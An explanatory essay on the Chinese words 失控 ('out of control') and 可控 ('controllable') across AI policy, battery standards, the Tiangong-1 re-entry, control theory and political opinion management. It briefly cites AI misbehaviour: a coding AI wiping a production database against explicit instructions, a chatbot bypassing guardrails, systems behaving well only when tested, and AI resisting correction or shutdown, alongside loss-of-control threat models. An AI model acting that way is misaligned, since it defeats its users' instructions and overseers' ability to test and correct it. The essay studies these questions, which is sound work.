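# What "out of control" (失控, shikong) and "controllable" (可控, kekong) ordinarily mean in Chinese political and engineering writing, and how this affects the reading of Chinese AI texts

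## What the Chinese words for control and loss of control mean

失控 (shikong) and 可控 (kekong) are everyday Chinese words built on 控制 (kongzhi), "control". 失控 means roughly "out of control" or "loss of control", and 可控 means "controllable" or "under control". Chinese speakers apply them to skidding cars, bad tempers, debts and crowds. In recent years Chinese officials, engineers and scholars have also used them for artificial intelligence, warning that it could become 失控 and asking that it stay 可控.

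English-speaking AI researchers have a phrase that looks like an exact match, "loss of control". Many of them mean something specific and terrible by it: AI systems that escape human control, with very large and perhaps irreversible harm. Whether a given Chinese writer means that too can be hard to tell. Take two sentences:

- 汽车失控了。(Qiche shikong le.) "The car went out of control."
- 人工智能失控了。(Rengong zhineng shikong le.) "The AI went out of control."

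The two sentences are identical apart from the subject. Most people who hear the first will picture a few dangerous seconds on a road. The second could describe a customer-service program that has started insulting people or the end of human government, and readers can't tell which from the grammar. Chinese readers work it out from context, but someone reading a translated policy document abroad often has less context.

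### Bows, horses and limits

The character 控 (kong) originally meant "draw a bow", according to the entry *控* in the online dictionary zdic, which cites the Han dynasty dictionary *Shuowen*, where the character is explained as "pull". The entry then gives the senses of reining in a horse and of control in general, illustrating the latter with a line by the Tang poet Wang Bo about a city that commands the regions around it. In both physical senses, a person holds back something that would fly off if released. The sense of reining in a horse is reflected in the idiom 脱缰之马 (tuo jiang zhi ma), "a horse that has slipped its reins". Taiwan's Ministry of Education, in its entry *脫韁之馬*, explains the idiom as a figure for an unrestrained person or a thing that has lost control, and gives the example of a child who listens to nobody.

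In modern Chinese, 控 usually appears in compounds such as 控制, where it is joined with 制 (zhi), "restrain". The Chinese Wiktionary entry for 控制 defines the verb as operating a thing, or restraining it so that it does not go beyond its range or move about at will. The definition therefore covers both steering a thing, which means getting it to do what somebody wants, and setting limits on it. A thing can stay inside its limits with nobody steering it, like a dog in a fenced yard. The entry's examples include controlling population growth, a gang controlling a district, and a character in a novel gritting his teeth and controlling his feelings so that not one tear falls.

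失 (shi) means "lose", and 失控 is short for 失去控制 (shiqu kongzhi), "lose control". The entry *失控 shīkòng*, from the open dictionary CC-CEDICT, gives one definition, "to go out of control". The learners' dictionary p8nda, under *失控*, adds "to lose control" and calls the word "a direct and transparent compound". The word's use is less transparent than its characters. The example sentences under *失控* in the popular Chinese–English dictionary 金山词霸 (Jinshan Ciba) describe a runaway car hitting an elderly couple, a man losing his temper, a rocket tumbling shortly after lift-off and, with no harm to anyone, a novel pulling its reader along like a runaway train.

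### What the verb leaves out

失控 normally takes no object. Its subject is whatever has gone out of control, and the sentence is complete without mentioning who was supposed to control it. One of p8nda's examples is 汽车在冰面上失控了, "the car went out of control on the ice", which doesn't mention the driver. The usual English sentence for the same event, "the driver lost control of the car", mentions both the driver and the car.

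When the subject is a person, the one who loses control is also the one who gets out of control. One example in Hanyuguide's entry *失控* is about a man who becomes 失控 when drunk. English "lose control" works the same way when it has no object, and Wiktionary's entry for it gives only this meaning, of no longer governing one's own emotions or actions. This can mislead translators, because "the AI lost control" sounds in English as if the AI lost its temper. When the subject is a situation (局面, jumian), as in p8nda's "the situation has completely spiraled out of control", a reader can't tell who lost control without knowing who was responsible for managing the situation.

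Chinese writers can specify who has lost control of what by using the pattern 失去对……的控制, "lose control of…", as in 人类失去对人工智能的控制, "humanity loses control of AI". But that sentence has twelve characters, while 失控 has only two and fits easily into the four-character phrases that Chinese policy writers like, such as 防范失控 (fangfan shikong), "guard against loss of control".

The verb also doesn't indicate how bad the loss of control is or how long it lasts. Writers add an adverb like 完全 (wanquan), "completely", or leave the reader to infer the scale from the subject. The particle 了 (le) at the end of these sentences marks a change of state but doesn't imply that the change is permanent. In another of p8nda's examples, a woman bursts into tears, which is presumably temporary.

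The same is true in English. Dictionary.com's entry for "out of control" gives housing costs and unruly children as examples, and dates the underlying sense of "control" as "restraint" to the late 1500s.

可 (ke) means "can" or "-able", so 可控 describes something that can be controlled, again without specifying by whom. It is not quite the opposite of 失控, which refers to an event rather than an ability. An official may call a risk 可控 because the authorities could contain it, whether or not they have yet done so.

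### Who is writing, and the word 安全

可控 often appears in policy beside another ambiguous word, 安全 (anquan). It can mean "safety", protection from accidents, or "security", protection from people who mean harm, so translators have to choose. In the English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a set of rules for government offices, the translator explains in a note that they used their discretion in translating 安全 as "safety", "security" or "safety and security". So when an English translation calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", the suggestion of hackers or foreign spies may come from the translator, because the Chinese phrase would also cover a plain malfunction.

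A Chinese text's authority also matters, and it depends on who wrote the text. Communist Party leaders and the Party's central documents set the phrases that lower officials repeat. Ministries and agencies then turn those phrases into rules and guidance. The guidelines just mentioned are typical. The internet regulator issued them with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and their stated purpose, in the first sentence, is to implement decisions of the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet. Standards bodies write more technical documents. One of them, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, issued China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which guide companies and researchers but are not laws. Party newspapers and news agencies explain policy and build support for it but cannot make it. Scholars at universities and think tanks have even less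 authority, but they are often the only people in the system who define the words they use.

A sentence about 失控 from the top of this ladder is good evidence of political attention but may be poor evidence of exactly what the speaker meant, while the reverse tends to be true lower down.

### A Chinese attempt at a definition

The fullest attempt to define 失控 for AI is an entry in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual publication of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law and belongs to the centre's working group on AI terms, wrote the entry, which is dated 28 December 2025. It is one legal scholar's proposal, and nobody in government has to follow it.

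Writing at the end of 2025, more than a year after the first of the Frameworks appeared, Li observes that Chinese literature still contains no definition of 失控 in the context of AI. Li therefore works from the ordinary meaning, in which 失控 is the opposite of 控制 (control) and covers whatever falls short of it. Drawing on general usage and a 2024 textbook about military command, Li takes control to mean being able to assess a thing clearly and accurately and to correct the process as it goes along.

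Under this approach, whether a system is 失控 depends entirely on how strictly one defines control. If control means that a system always does what its makers intended, nearly every AI model in use is 失控 some of the time, but very few are if it means only that somebody can switch the system off.

Li then separates two dimensions of the word. In the first, a person or machine stops running according to established rules or human wishes. In the second, humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A delivery robot that wanders off its route is breaking the rules, but it is still manageable if a worker can pick it up. A trading program might follow its design exactly and still act too fast for anyone to intervene.

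The proposed definition for AI joins the two with an "or". An AI system is 失控 if it fails to run toward the goals that humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Such breadth is odd because Li's main reference for the definition is a passage in version 2.0 of the Frameworks about a catastrophic scenario, in which a future AI becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The definition leaves out most of what makes that scenario catastrophic.

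Two listed varieties widen the word's meaning further. "Behavioral" loss of control, from a Chinese white paper on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), happens when an agent leaves its preset course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The white paper attributes this to badly matched objectives, failures in managing resources, or drift as the agent evolves. The other variety, again from version 2.0 of the Frameworks, concerns knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists use an AI model to learn how to make such weapons, and the existing system of weapons controls stops working. States lose control of the knowledge, though the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. English-speaking AI researchers would normally call this misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI, and distinguish it from AI acting outside human control.

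The English half of the entry shows that 失控 can be read in several ways. 失控风险 (shikong fengxian, literally "失控 risk") appears as "uncontrolled risks" in one place and as "loss-of-control" risks in another, while 失控事件 ("失控 incidents") appears as incidents where AI "loses control". Chinese grammar allows all of these readings, though an uncontrolled risk is rather different from a risk of losing control.

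Li's most original suggestion comes from international law, where courts have used two tests to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of fighters it supports. Under "overall control", a state controls an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts in question. Li proposes applying both tests to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group.

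The legal distinction between overall and effective control can apply to AI agents. A company that trains an agent, gives it tools and sets its tasks has overall control of it. If the agent then deletes a customer's files without being told to, the company had no effective control of that act. An engineer could call the agent 失控 and a manager could deny it, and both could be right. The analogy is limited because the legal tests assign responsibility after the fact. A court can find that a state controlled an armed group without asking whether the state could have stopped it, while people discussing AI usually want to know whether anyone can stop the system.

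### English is elastic too

Like 失控, the English phrase "loss of control" has no single precise meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for one and could not find it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that usage in other industries did not settle the question, since the phrase can mean a car rotating away from its driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, a leak of personal data, or a missing radioactive source. 失控 could naturally describe all of these too.

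Definitions of loss of control written for AI also differ. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this has arguably happened already, when a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, used a much narrower definition, in which AI systems are outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The database case doesn't meet this definition because the user got control back easily.

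Stix and colleagues also noticed that the 2025 wording left open the case in which people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The definition in the 2026 edition of the Safety Report includes this case. It covers AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition and adopts it because it excludes lesser failures.

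Other recent English texts use the term more broadly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which would include an AI that is merely erratic. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper concedes that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control. These broader uses are close to the first half of Li's definition, while the Safety Report's version is closer to the self-aware AI in the Frameworks.

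Apollo's answer to the muddle is a scale with three grades:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: damage of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. They wanted to place each scenario by severity (how many people it hurts, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, and four of those ended in extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level event.

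The grades are useful, but the chart behind them is less reliable. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a mild problem that never ends. The least costly of their 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none falls in the bottom grade, deviation, where most ordinary uses of 失控 would belong. The incident-management paper notes that humanity could permanently lose control to AI without dying out, for example by being completely marginalised. Nobody could contain such an outcome, but it is not extinction, so it fits neither of the two upper grades well.

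In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic complaint that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. One group can therefore be in control of a situation that another group has lost control of, and losing control of a detail need not mean losing control of the whole. Li makes much the same point about levels with two legal tests.

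### Four questions

The gaps in the Chinese verb and the disagreements among English definitions fall in the same places. They suggest four questions to put to any use of 失控, 可控 or "loss of control":

1. What escapes?
2. From whose control?
3. How severe is the harm?
4. Can control be regained?

The last two questions need separate answers. For example, a car that kills a pedestrian comes to rest within seconds, so somebody regains control of it almost at once, but the harm is permanent. The table gives the answers for four of the cases above.

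| Case | What escapes | From whose control | How severe | Can control be regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on ice (p8nda) | A car | The driver's | From a dent to several deaths | Yes, within seconds |
| Wiped database (Stix and colleagues) | A coding AI | Its user's | Lost data at one company | Yes, easily |
| Weapons knowledge (Tsinghua CISS) | Knowledge of how to make weapons | That of states | Possibly mass casualties | Doubtful once the knowledge has spread |
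| Definition in the 2026 Safety Report | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Everyone's | Not specified, presumably very severe | Only at extreme cost, or never |

In Chinese texts about AI, the hardest question is often who lost control, because the unnamed controller could be a user, a company, the Chinese state or the human race. The sentence 人工智能失控了 ("the AI went out of control") identifies only what is out of control, and the reader has to get everything else from the surrounding text. Sometimes that text doesn't identify the controller either, and a translator who writes "humanity loses control of AI" has added something that isn't in the Chinese.

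## Engineering uses: vehicles, batteries, spacecraft and control theory

For engineers, 失控 is usually a kind of malfunction. When a car skids on ice, the driver turns the steering wheel and the front wheels turn with it, but the tyres have no grip and the car keeps going in the same direction. When a truck's brakes overheat on a long descent, the pedal still goes down but the truck doesn't slow. In both cases, the vehicle no longer does what the driver intends. Calling it 失控 doesn't imply that the vehicle has intentions of its own.

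The meaning of 失控 is less straightforward for batteries and spacecraft. A battery can be 失控 inside a car that is safe, and Chinese and foreign commentators disagreed for two years about whether a space station was 失控.

### A battery that heats itself

热失控 (re shikong), literally "heat out of control", is the Chinese term for thermal runaway, the process behind most of the alarming videos of burning electric cars. A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin film, the separator, between them. The energy in the cell is supposed to leave as current through a wire. In a runaway it comes out as heat instead:

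1. Damage, overcharging or a manufacturing fault makes one spot in the cell hot enough to melt the separator.
2. Current flows directly between the electrodes. This internal short circuit produces more heat.
3. The heat speeds up chemical reactions in the cell, which give off heat of their own.
4. The cell gets hotter still, and the reactions go faster again.

Not every hot cell ends this way, because cells also lose heat to their surroundings. In the simplest model,

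C × dT/dt = G(T) − L(T)

where T is the cell's temperature, C is its heat capacity, G is the rate at which it produces heat and L is the rate at which it loses heat. L rises roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the cell and its surroundings. G rises much faster, roughly exponentially. Below some critical temperature L is larger and the cell cools down without help. Above it G is larger, and the gap widens until the cell has used up its reactants. Clemens (2025), in *No fire no explosion safety standards for EV batteries*, puts the same condition in words: the battery generates heat faster than it can dissipate it.

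Engineers revising China's battery standard encountered this threshold when they deliberately triggered thermal runaway in test cells. Their official drafting notes (编制说明) of April 2024 describe using a small heater placed inside the cell. At 450 watts, the heater triggered runaway in a lithium iron phosphate cell in 0.4 minutes. At 180 watts, a heater of the same size took 26.8 minutes. With too little power, a cell might not run away at all, presumably because heat leaked out almost as fast as it went in. In another test, a nickel-based cell holding about 550 watt-hours ran away within 32 seconds. By then the heater had supplied less than 0.5% as much energy as the cell held, so nearly all the heat that followed came from the cell itself.

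The 2020 edition of the standard defines 热失控 as a chain of heat-releasing reactions that causes the battery's temperature to rise 不可控 (bu kekong), "uncontrollably". *GB43854—2024* (2024), the standard for electric-bicycle batteries, copies this definition word for word. The United Nations vehicle regulations, cited for comparison in the drafting notes, define the same event as a sharp change in the rate at which the battery heats itself, and do not mention control.

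The Chinese laboratory definition of 失控 in a battery cell is also numerical. The cell's temperature must rise by at least 1°C per second for more than three seconds, and either its voltage must have dropped by more than a quarter or it must have reached its maximum operating temperature. An engineer can therefore tell to within a few seconds when a cell became 失控, which nobody can do for a crowd or an AI model.

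### What the battery standard requires

The standard, GB 38031, is mandatory. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2021), the 2020 edition required a car to warn its passengers five minutes before a runaway put them in danger. The battery was then allowed to burn, as long as people had time to get out.

The new edition, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), came out on 28 March 2025 and took effect on 1 July 2026. When testers send one cell into thermal runaway, the battery pack must not catch fire or explode. The alarm must now sound no later than five minutes after the cell's runaway begins, instead of five minutes before the danger. In tests on a whole vehicle, no smoke may enter the passenger compartment before the alarm or in the five minutes after it. A manufacturer that tests only the pack must supply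 documents explaining why smoke would not endanger the passengers.

Sources differ on how long testers must watch the battery. BEST Magazine's *China to implement new EV battery safety standard in 2026* reports that the battery must stay below 60°C for two hours. According to the drafting notes, testers must watch for at least two hours and can stop only when every monitored point is at 60°C or less. The second version is more plausible, since a cell in thermal runaway is itself far hotter than 60°C.

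The standard also adds two tests. In the first, a fast-charging cell goes from 20% to 80% charge in no more than 15 minutes, 300 times, and must then survive a short circuit without fire or explosion. Xinhua's *China's new EV battery safety standard to take effect in July 2026* (2025) also lists the second, a blow to the underside of the pack. The April 2024 draft proposed using a steel hemisphere 30 mm across, a size based on damage to 317 real packs.

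The rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2026. Types approved earlier generally have until July 2027, according to Battery-Tech's *China Mandates New Mandatory EV Battery Safety Standards*. By February 2024, 78% of 36 car and battery companies surveyed already had the technology to prevent fire and explosion, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网).

The standard assumes that a cell will eventually go into 热失控 (thermal runaway) and requires that the effects stay inside the pack. The spread of runaway from cell to cell has a separate name, 热扩散 (re kuosan), usually translated as "thermal diffusion" or "thermal propagation". A Chinese engineer can therefore call a cell 失控 and the car around it 安全 (safe) without contradiction.

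Officials use the term just as calmly. In a fire-safety presentation, Shanghai's emergency management bureau (上海市应急管理局) attributes a car-park fire in Huizhou in August 2024 to 热失控 in a second-hand car's battery. The fire destroyed three cars and several electric bicycles, and nobody was hurt.

### The Tiangong-1 argument

China launched Tiangong-1 ("Heavenly Palace 1"), its first space station, in September 2011 and planned to bring it down in an empty part of the South Pacific at the end of its working life. The station stopped working on 16 March 2016. Pardini and Anselmo (2019) write in *Monitoring the Orbital Decay of the Chinese Space Station Tiangong-1* that ground controllers lost contact with it, probably because its power failed. China did not give a reason.

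Thin air slows anything in low orbit and makes it gradually sink, so controllers have to fire a station's engines now and then to raise it again. They could no longer do this for Tiangong-1, which sank from about 390 km in March 2016 to about 250 km two years later.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Chinese space lab is about to crash and burn* recounts that British newspapers were already running "out of control" headlines in 2016. In May 2017 China's mission to the UN in Vienna instead reported a 功能失效 (gongneng shixiao), a "functional failure", and said that China was tracking the orbit continuously and closely. The mission's second note, in December, added that the station's 飞行姿态稳定 (feixing zitai wending), "flight attitude is stable". Attitude is the direction in which a spacecraft points. The official English version has "stabilized attitude control", although the Chinese phrase has no word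 for "control". The addition matters because an object can hold a steady attitude without anyone commanding it, as a dart does.

In January 2018 the denials became more specific. China Daily's *Experts* (2018) reports that Zhu Zongpeng, chief designer of the space laboratory system, rejected the "out of control" stories. He said China was monitoring the station closely and its debris would fall into a designated area of sea. A Global Times article by Yuan Wei and Liu Yang quoted an unnamed Chinese space expert who called the 失控 claim a rumour spread by foreign media. The expert said the station would brake several times and fall 受控 (shoukong), "under control", into the South Pacific.

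Yuan and Liu then compared two weekly bulletins from China's space programme. The station's average altitude had fallen from 289.1 km to 286.5 km, and they concluded that it had been descending under control all along. The figures don't support this, because air resistance explains the whole descent. A drop of 2.6 km in a week is about 370 metres a day, and Pardini and Anselmo measured an average of 389 metres a day in January 2018 for a station that they describe as sinking without control.

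The European Space Agency's *FAQ on Tiangong-1 reentry* is more specific. It explains that, as far as anyone could confirm, ground teams could no longer command the station's engines. It calls the station "uncontrolled in the sense of orbit maintenance", but notes reports that the station's attitude was stable and that China had not clearly confirmed the loss.

The station came down over the central South Pacific at about 8:15 a.m. Beijing time on 2 April 2018. DW's *China's Tiangong-1 spacecraft breaks up on re-entry* (2018) reports that China's space office had first forecast a re-entry near Ascension Island in the South Atlantic and then one off the coast of Brazil. The actual location was not far from where space agencies usually dump old spacecraft, but ESA put this down to chance. The South Atlantic forecast shortly beforehand also suggests that the operator was not steering the station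 to the South Pacific.

Just before the re-entry, Huanqiu, the website of the same Global Times, ran an article with a quite different message from January's. It reported that the station was in fact flying "not under control", 不受控 (bu shoukong), and that China's space authorities had avoided describing it that way.

For ESA, control meant the ability to fire the engines and choose where the station fell. In its notes to the UN, China stressed that it knew where the station was, that the structure was intact and that the danger was small. Zhu's statement combines elements of both. In the English version quoted by David in *China's Tiangong-1 space lab out of control statements*, Zhu says that China expects "to allow it to fall", which suggests that China had a choice.

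On a charitable reading, Chinese officials heard 失控 as an accusation of endangering the public and were answering that accusation. They were largely right about the danger. Pardini and Anselmo cite a risk of less than one in a trillion that debris would hit any given person. The chance that it would hurt someone somewhere was nearer one in a thousand, about ten times the usual alert threshold. But the charitable reading doesn't justify the promise of several braking manoeuvres, which was a false claim about engines.

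Chinese space agencies use the engineering meaning when it fits the facts. CAST's *Tianzhou-3 cargo craft re-enters atmosphere under control* (2022) describes a cargo ship that came down in its planned stretch of the South Pacific.

### What "controllable" means in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has an exact definition of "controllable". Chinese textbooks call this property 能控性 (nengkongxing) or 可控性 (kekongxing). The second term is 可控 with a noun ending.

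The standard case is a linear system,

x' = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers that describe the system's state, and x' is the rate at which they change. The matrix A gives the way the system moves if left alone. The input u is whatever the operator can vary, such as engine thrust, and the matrix B gives the effect of that input on the state. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some choice of input brings it to any other state in a finite time. The test, which goes back to the work of Rudolf Kalman around 1960, is to write the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side:

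[B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable exactly when this combined matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, AB contains the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on. Powers of A above n − 1 add no new directions, so the list can stop there.

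A cart on a straight track has two state variables, position p and velocity v. Position changes at the rate v, so

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

Suppose first that the operator has a motor, which changes the velocity. Then B is the column (0, 1) and AB is the column (1, 0). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. The operator can move it one metre in two seconds, starting and ending at rest, by accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second and braking at the same rate for the next.

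Now suppose that the input changes only the position, so the equations are p' = v + u and v' = 0. Then B is (1, 0), AB is (0, 0) and the rank is 1. This is roughly the situation of a passenger walking along the aisle of a moving train, where p is the passenger's position along the track and v is the train's speed. The passenger can walk forwards or back but can't change the train's speed.

The definition puts no limit on the size of the input, so a system can count as controllable even if controlling it would require an engine that nobody could build. The definition also does not depend on whether the operator is competent, well-intentioned or attentive.

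Control theory has had an unusual standing in China because of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who published *Engineering Cybernetics* in the United States in 1954, returned to China the next year and later led its missile programme. The Chinese word for cybernetics is 控制论 (kongzhilun), literally "theory of control". Some of the same people have used 控制 in both engineering and politics. Qian's student and colleague Song Jian, also a missile scientist, applied the mathematics of control theory to China's population, and his projections helped make the case for the one-child policy.

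### Steerable, steered and safe

Chinese has separate words for three things that were conflated in the Tiangong-1 argument. 可控 means that somebody could steer a thing, 受控 that somebody is steering it, and 安全 that it won't do harm. As the table shows, these can be true or false in various combinations, which everyday talk of "control" tends to hide.

| Case | Could somebody steer it? | Is somebody steering it? | Is it safe? |
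|---|---|---|---|
| A car with good brakes rolling downhill, its driver asleep | Yes | No | No |
| A car whose driver aims it at a crowd | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiangong-1 in early 2018 | No | No | Very nearly |
| One cell in runaway, in a pack that meets the 2025 standard | No | No | Yes, for the passengers |

The words don't always follow this pattern. "Controlled fusion", the attempt to get usable power from the reaction that drives the sun, is 受控核聚变 (shoukong hejubian) in formal writing and 可控核聚变 (kekong hejubian) in most newspapers. Both adjectives distinguish it from a hydrogen bomb, which releases its fusion energy all at once. But unlike a battery, which overheats when it goes out of control, a fusion reactor stops producing energy if its operators lose control of the hot plasma, because the plasma cools, though it may damage the machine first. So 可控 in this phrase mostly means that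 the reactor will work, not that it will contain a reaction that would otherwise run away.

### How much of this carries over to AI

The sense of "out of control" as deviation applies easily to AI. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files has deviated from what its user intended, as a skidding car deviates from the road. Engineers have long dealt with this kind of failure, and their usual remedies, such as sensors, alarms, limits and emergency stops, make sense for AI too.

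The engineering sense of "out of control" also covers feedback, which can make it apply to very large events. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, the process resembles thermal runaway in a battery, with each round speeding up the next. As in a battery, the process might die out below some threshold and accelerate above it. A battery cell's runaway ends when its reactants are used up, but nobody knows where the corresponding limit lies for AI. A Chinese engineer who compares AI to a malfunctioning machine therefore does not necessarily have a small accident in mind.

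The malfunction sense of 失控 doesn't involve a system that pursues goals of its own. Neither Tiangong-1 nor a burning battery cell had any, and in the equation x' = Ax + Bu, the matrix A doesn't change in response to the operator's plans. An AI system that resisted correction would be more like a second player with its own input, which it chooses after seeing what the operator does. Engineers can model such an opponent with the theory of differential games, which grew out of work in the 1950s on missiles chasing aircraft, but 失控 on its own doesn't imply an opponent. A Chinese writer who means that an AI might deceive its makers or refuse to be switched off has to say so explicitly.

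The difference also affects testing. Battery engineers can drive a nail into a cell to learn how cells of that type will behave on the road, because a cell reacts the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, so passing is weaker evidence that the system will stay 可控.

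## Political uses: public opinion, social order and crises

In Chinese politics, 失控 (out of control) usually describes a crowd, a rumour or a person under supervision. Unlike a skidding car, the people involved can react to officials' attempts at control and sometimes try to evade them. When censors delete a phrase, for example, internet users replace it with a pun that the filters don't recognise.

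A place can also be 失控 without being chaotic. In December 2011 the residents of Wukan, a fishing village in Guangdong province, drove out local Party officials in a dispute over land and set up roadblocks against the police. Life inside the village was fairly orderly, but from the provincial government's point of view the village was 失控 because no official could give orders there. Provincial leaders regained control within weeks, largely by negotiating.

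Official rules seldom contain the word 失控. They are instructions to officials, so they use 控制 ("control") or 管控 (guankong, "manage and control") and describe failure in other terms. None of the three emergency documents discussed next, from a province, a town and the central government, contains 失控, but each shows what officials think losing control would involve.

### Public opinion that heats up

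舆情 (yuqing) is public opinion as officials monitor and manage it. In a 2012 article on urban public safety, Xu Shifu of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law defines online 舆情 as the sum of the emotions, opinions and behavioural tendencies of a number of internet users about an event. The behavioural tendencies presumably worry officials most, since angry readers may protest outside a government office. Xu calls online opinion a new "symptom" of public-safety crises, which can gather suddenly and "implode".

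Henan province's trial rules for online-opinion emergencies, dated 9 September 2018, set out a procedure for addressing this worry. The text is an internal document posted on DocumentCloud, so it is weaker evidence than a published law. Its stated aim is to stop negative opinion from "fermenting" (发酵) and escalating into a major ideological incident. If a topic is heating up too fast, local internet offices ask the provincial office to "cool it down" (降温). The drafters seem to think of opinion much as battery engineers think of a hot cell, as something that can start to escalate on its own.

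Nine kinds of content trigger emergency control. They include rumours about central leaders, open letters, calls to action, and footage of crowds blocking roads or surrounding government offices. The response then runs roughly as follows:

1. The local internet office immediately sends a control order (管控指令) to the platforms and media in its area.
2. The platforms carry out the order within 30 minutes, or within an hour if there is a lot to deal with or small websites are involved.
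3. If the office still "cannot control the spread of harmful information" (无法控制有害信息扩散), it reports to the provincial office at once.
4. Platforms silence or ban the accounts responsible, and in serious cases the police track down the people behind them.

Step 3 is the closest the Henan rules come to describing 失控. Harmful information is no longer under the local internet office's control, and the remedy is to bring in a higher office.

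The rules also cover more than deletion. They describe solving the underlying problem offline as "fundamental". If criticism is mostly true, officials are supposed to accept it and promise to put things right. They should normally publish accurate information within an hour but be "cautious" about causes. Organised commentators can then steer the discussion, if necessary to a different topic.

At lower levels of government, the main concern can be publicity. Huinan, a town in Shanghai with more than 330,000 people, adopted an emergency plan for negative public opinion (舆情) in March 2023. Its four levels depend on whether coverage appears in the town's own media, across the district, across Shanghai, or in national or foreign media. A problem's level may therefore have little to do with how many people it has hurt. By these definitions, a fatal fire covered only by the town's media is at the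 lowest level, while an embarrassing video of a local official that reaches national television is at the highest.

The central government's published advice puts more weight on answering the public. A 2016 State Council notice requires officials to monitor, assess and respond to online opinion, and warns them against reacting slowly or passively. Chen (2025), in *Internet reshapes government-public dialogue, experts urge balanced approach to responsiveness*, describes local governments responding to incidents involving food, labour rights and law enforcement by giving interviews, publishing notices and having higher-level authorities investigate.

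Companies do much of the daily work of managing public opinion, and regulators can punish them for minor failures. Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, report that regulators penalised the social media platforms Weibo and Kuaishou because celebrity gossip and trivia had filled their trending lists. This content was unlikely to cause unrest, but the platforms had failed to manage the lists. Regulators also act against users directly. *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (China Media Project, 2023) describes a 2023 sweep in which the national internet regulator closed 1,660 accounts for allegedly disturbing social order or inventing government policies.

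Some Chinese scholars think this goes too far. In a 2018 article on penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the legal scholar Yin Peipei points out that the law requires platforms to act on illegal information that they have discovered. Yin argues that in practice agencies punish platforms without considering whether they were at fault, and attributes this partly to an excessive pursuit of the "controllability" (可控性, kekongxing) of future order. Yin seems to use the word much more loosely than control engineers do, to mean that nothing in society will surprise the authorities.

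### Crowds and emergencies

China's national emergency plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025, covers disasters of every kind. It classes "mass incidents" (群体性事件), the official term for events such as protests and riots, as social-security events, along with terrorism, crime and financial shocks.

Whoever is in charge where an emergency happens must act immediately to 控制事态 (kongzhi shitai), "control the situation". 事态 refers to how events are developing, so a protest can be 失控 in this sense before anyone is violent, if it keeps growing whatever the authorities do. When an emergency is too much for a local government, the next level up provides support or takes over command. The plan also forbids local authorities from delaying, falsifying or concealing reports. They have a motive to do so, because a situation that is 失控 reflects badly on whoever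 was supposed to control it.

Some plans cover particular kinds of crowd. A district of Jiamusi, in the northeast, has one from February 2026 for groups who come to petition the government. It sets out three levels of response and has a chapter on controlling the scene (现场管控), though its stated aims include protecting the petitioners' lawful rights as well as social stability. China Labour Bulletin's *Regulations urge police to handle mass protests with care* (2007) introduces internal police rules that recommend caution at protests. One likely reason is that heavy-handed policing can itself make a crowd go out of control (失控).

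### People whom officials can't find

A drunk man who is 失控 has lost control of himself. But when police describe a drug user as 失控, they may mean only that they don't know where the person is, and the person could be calm and even sober.

Officials have two words for failures of supervision that are more precise than 失控. Someone who is 脱管 (tuoguan) has "slipped out of management", for instance by moving away without telling anyone. Someone who is 漏管 (louguan) has been "missed by management", perhaps because a court and a local justice office each thought the other was handling the case. Local notices often combine 脱管 and 失控 as 脱管失控.

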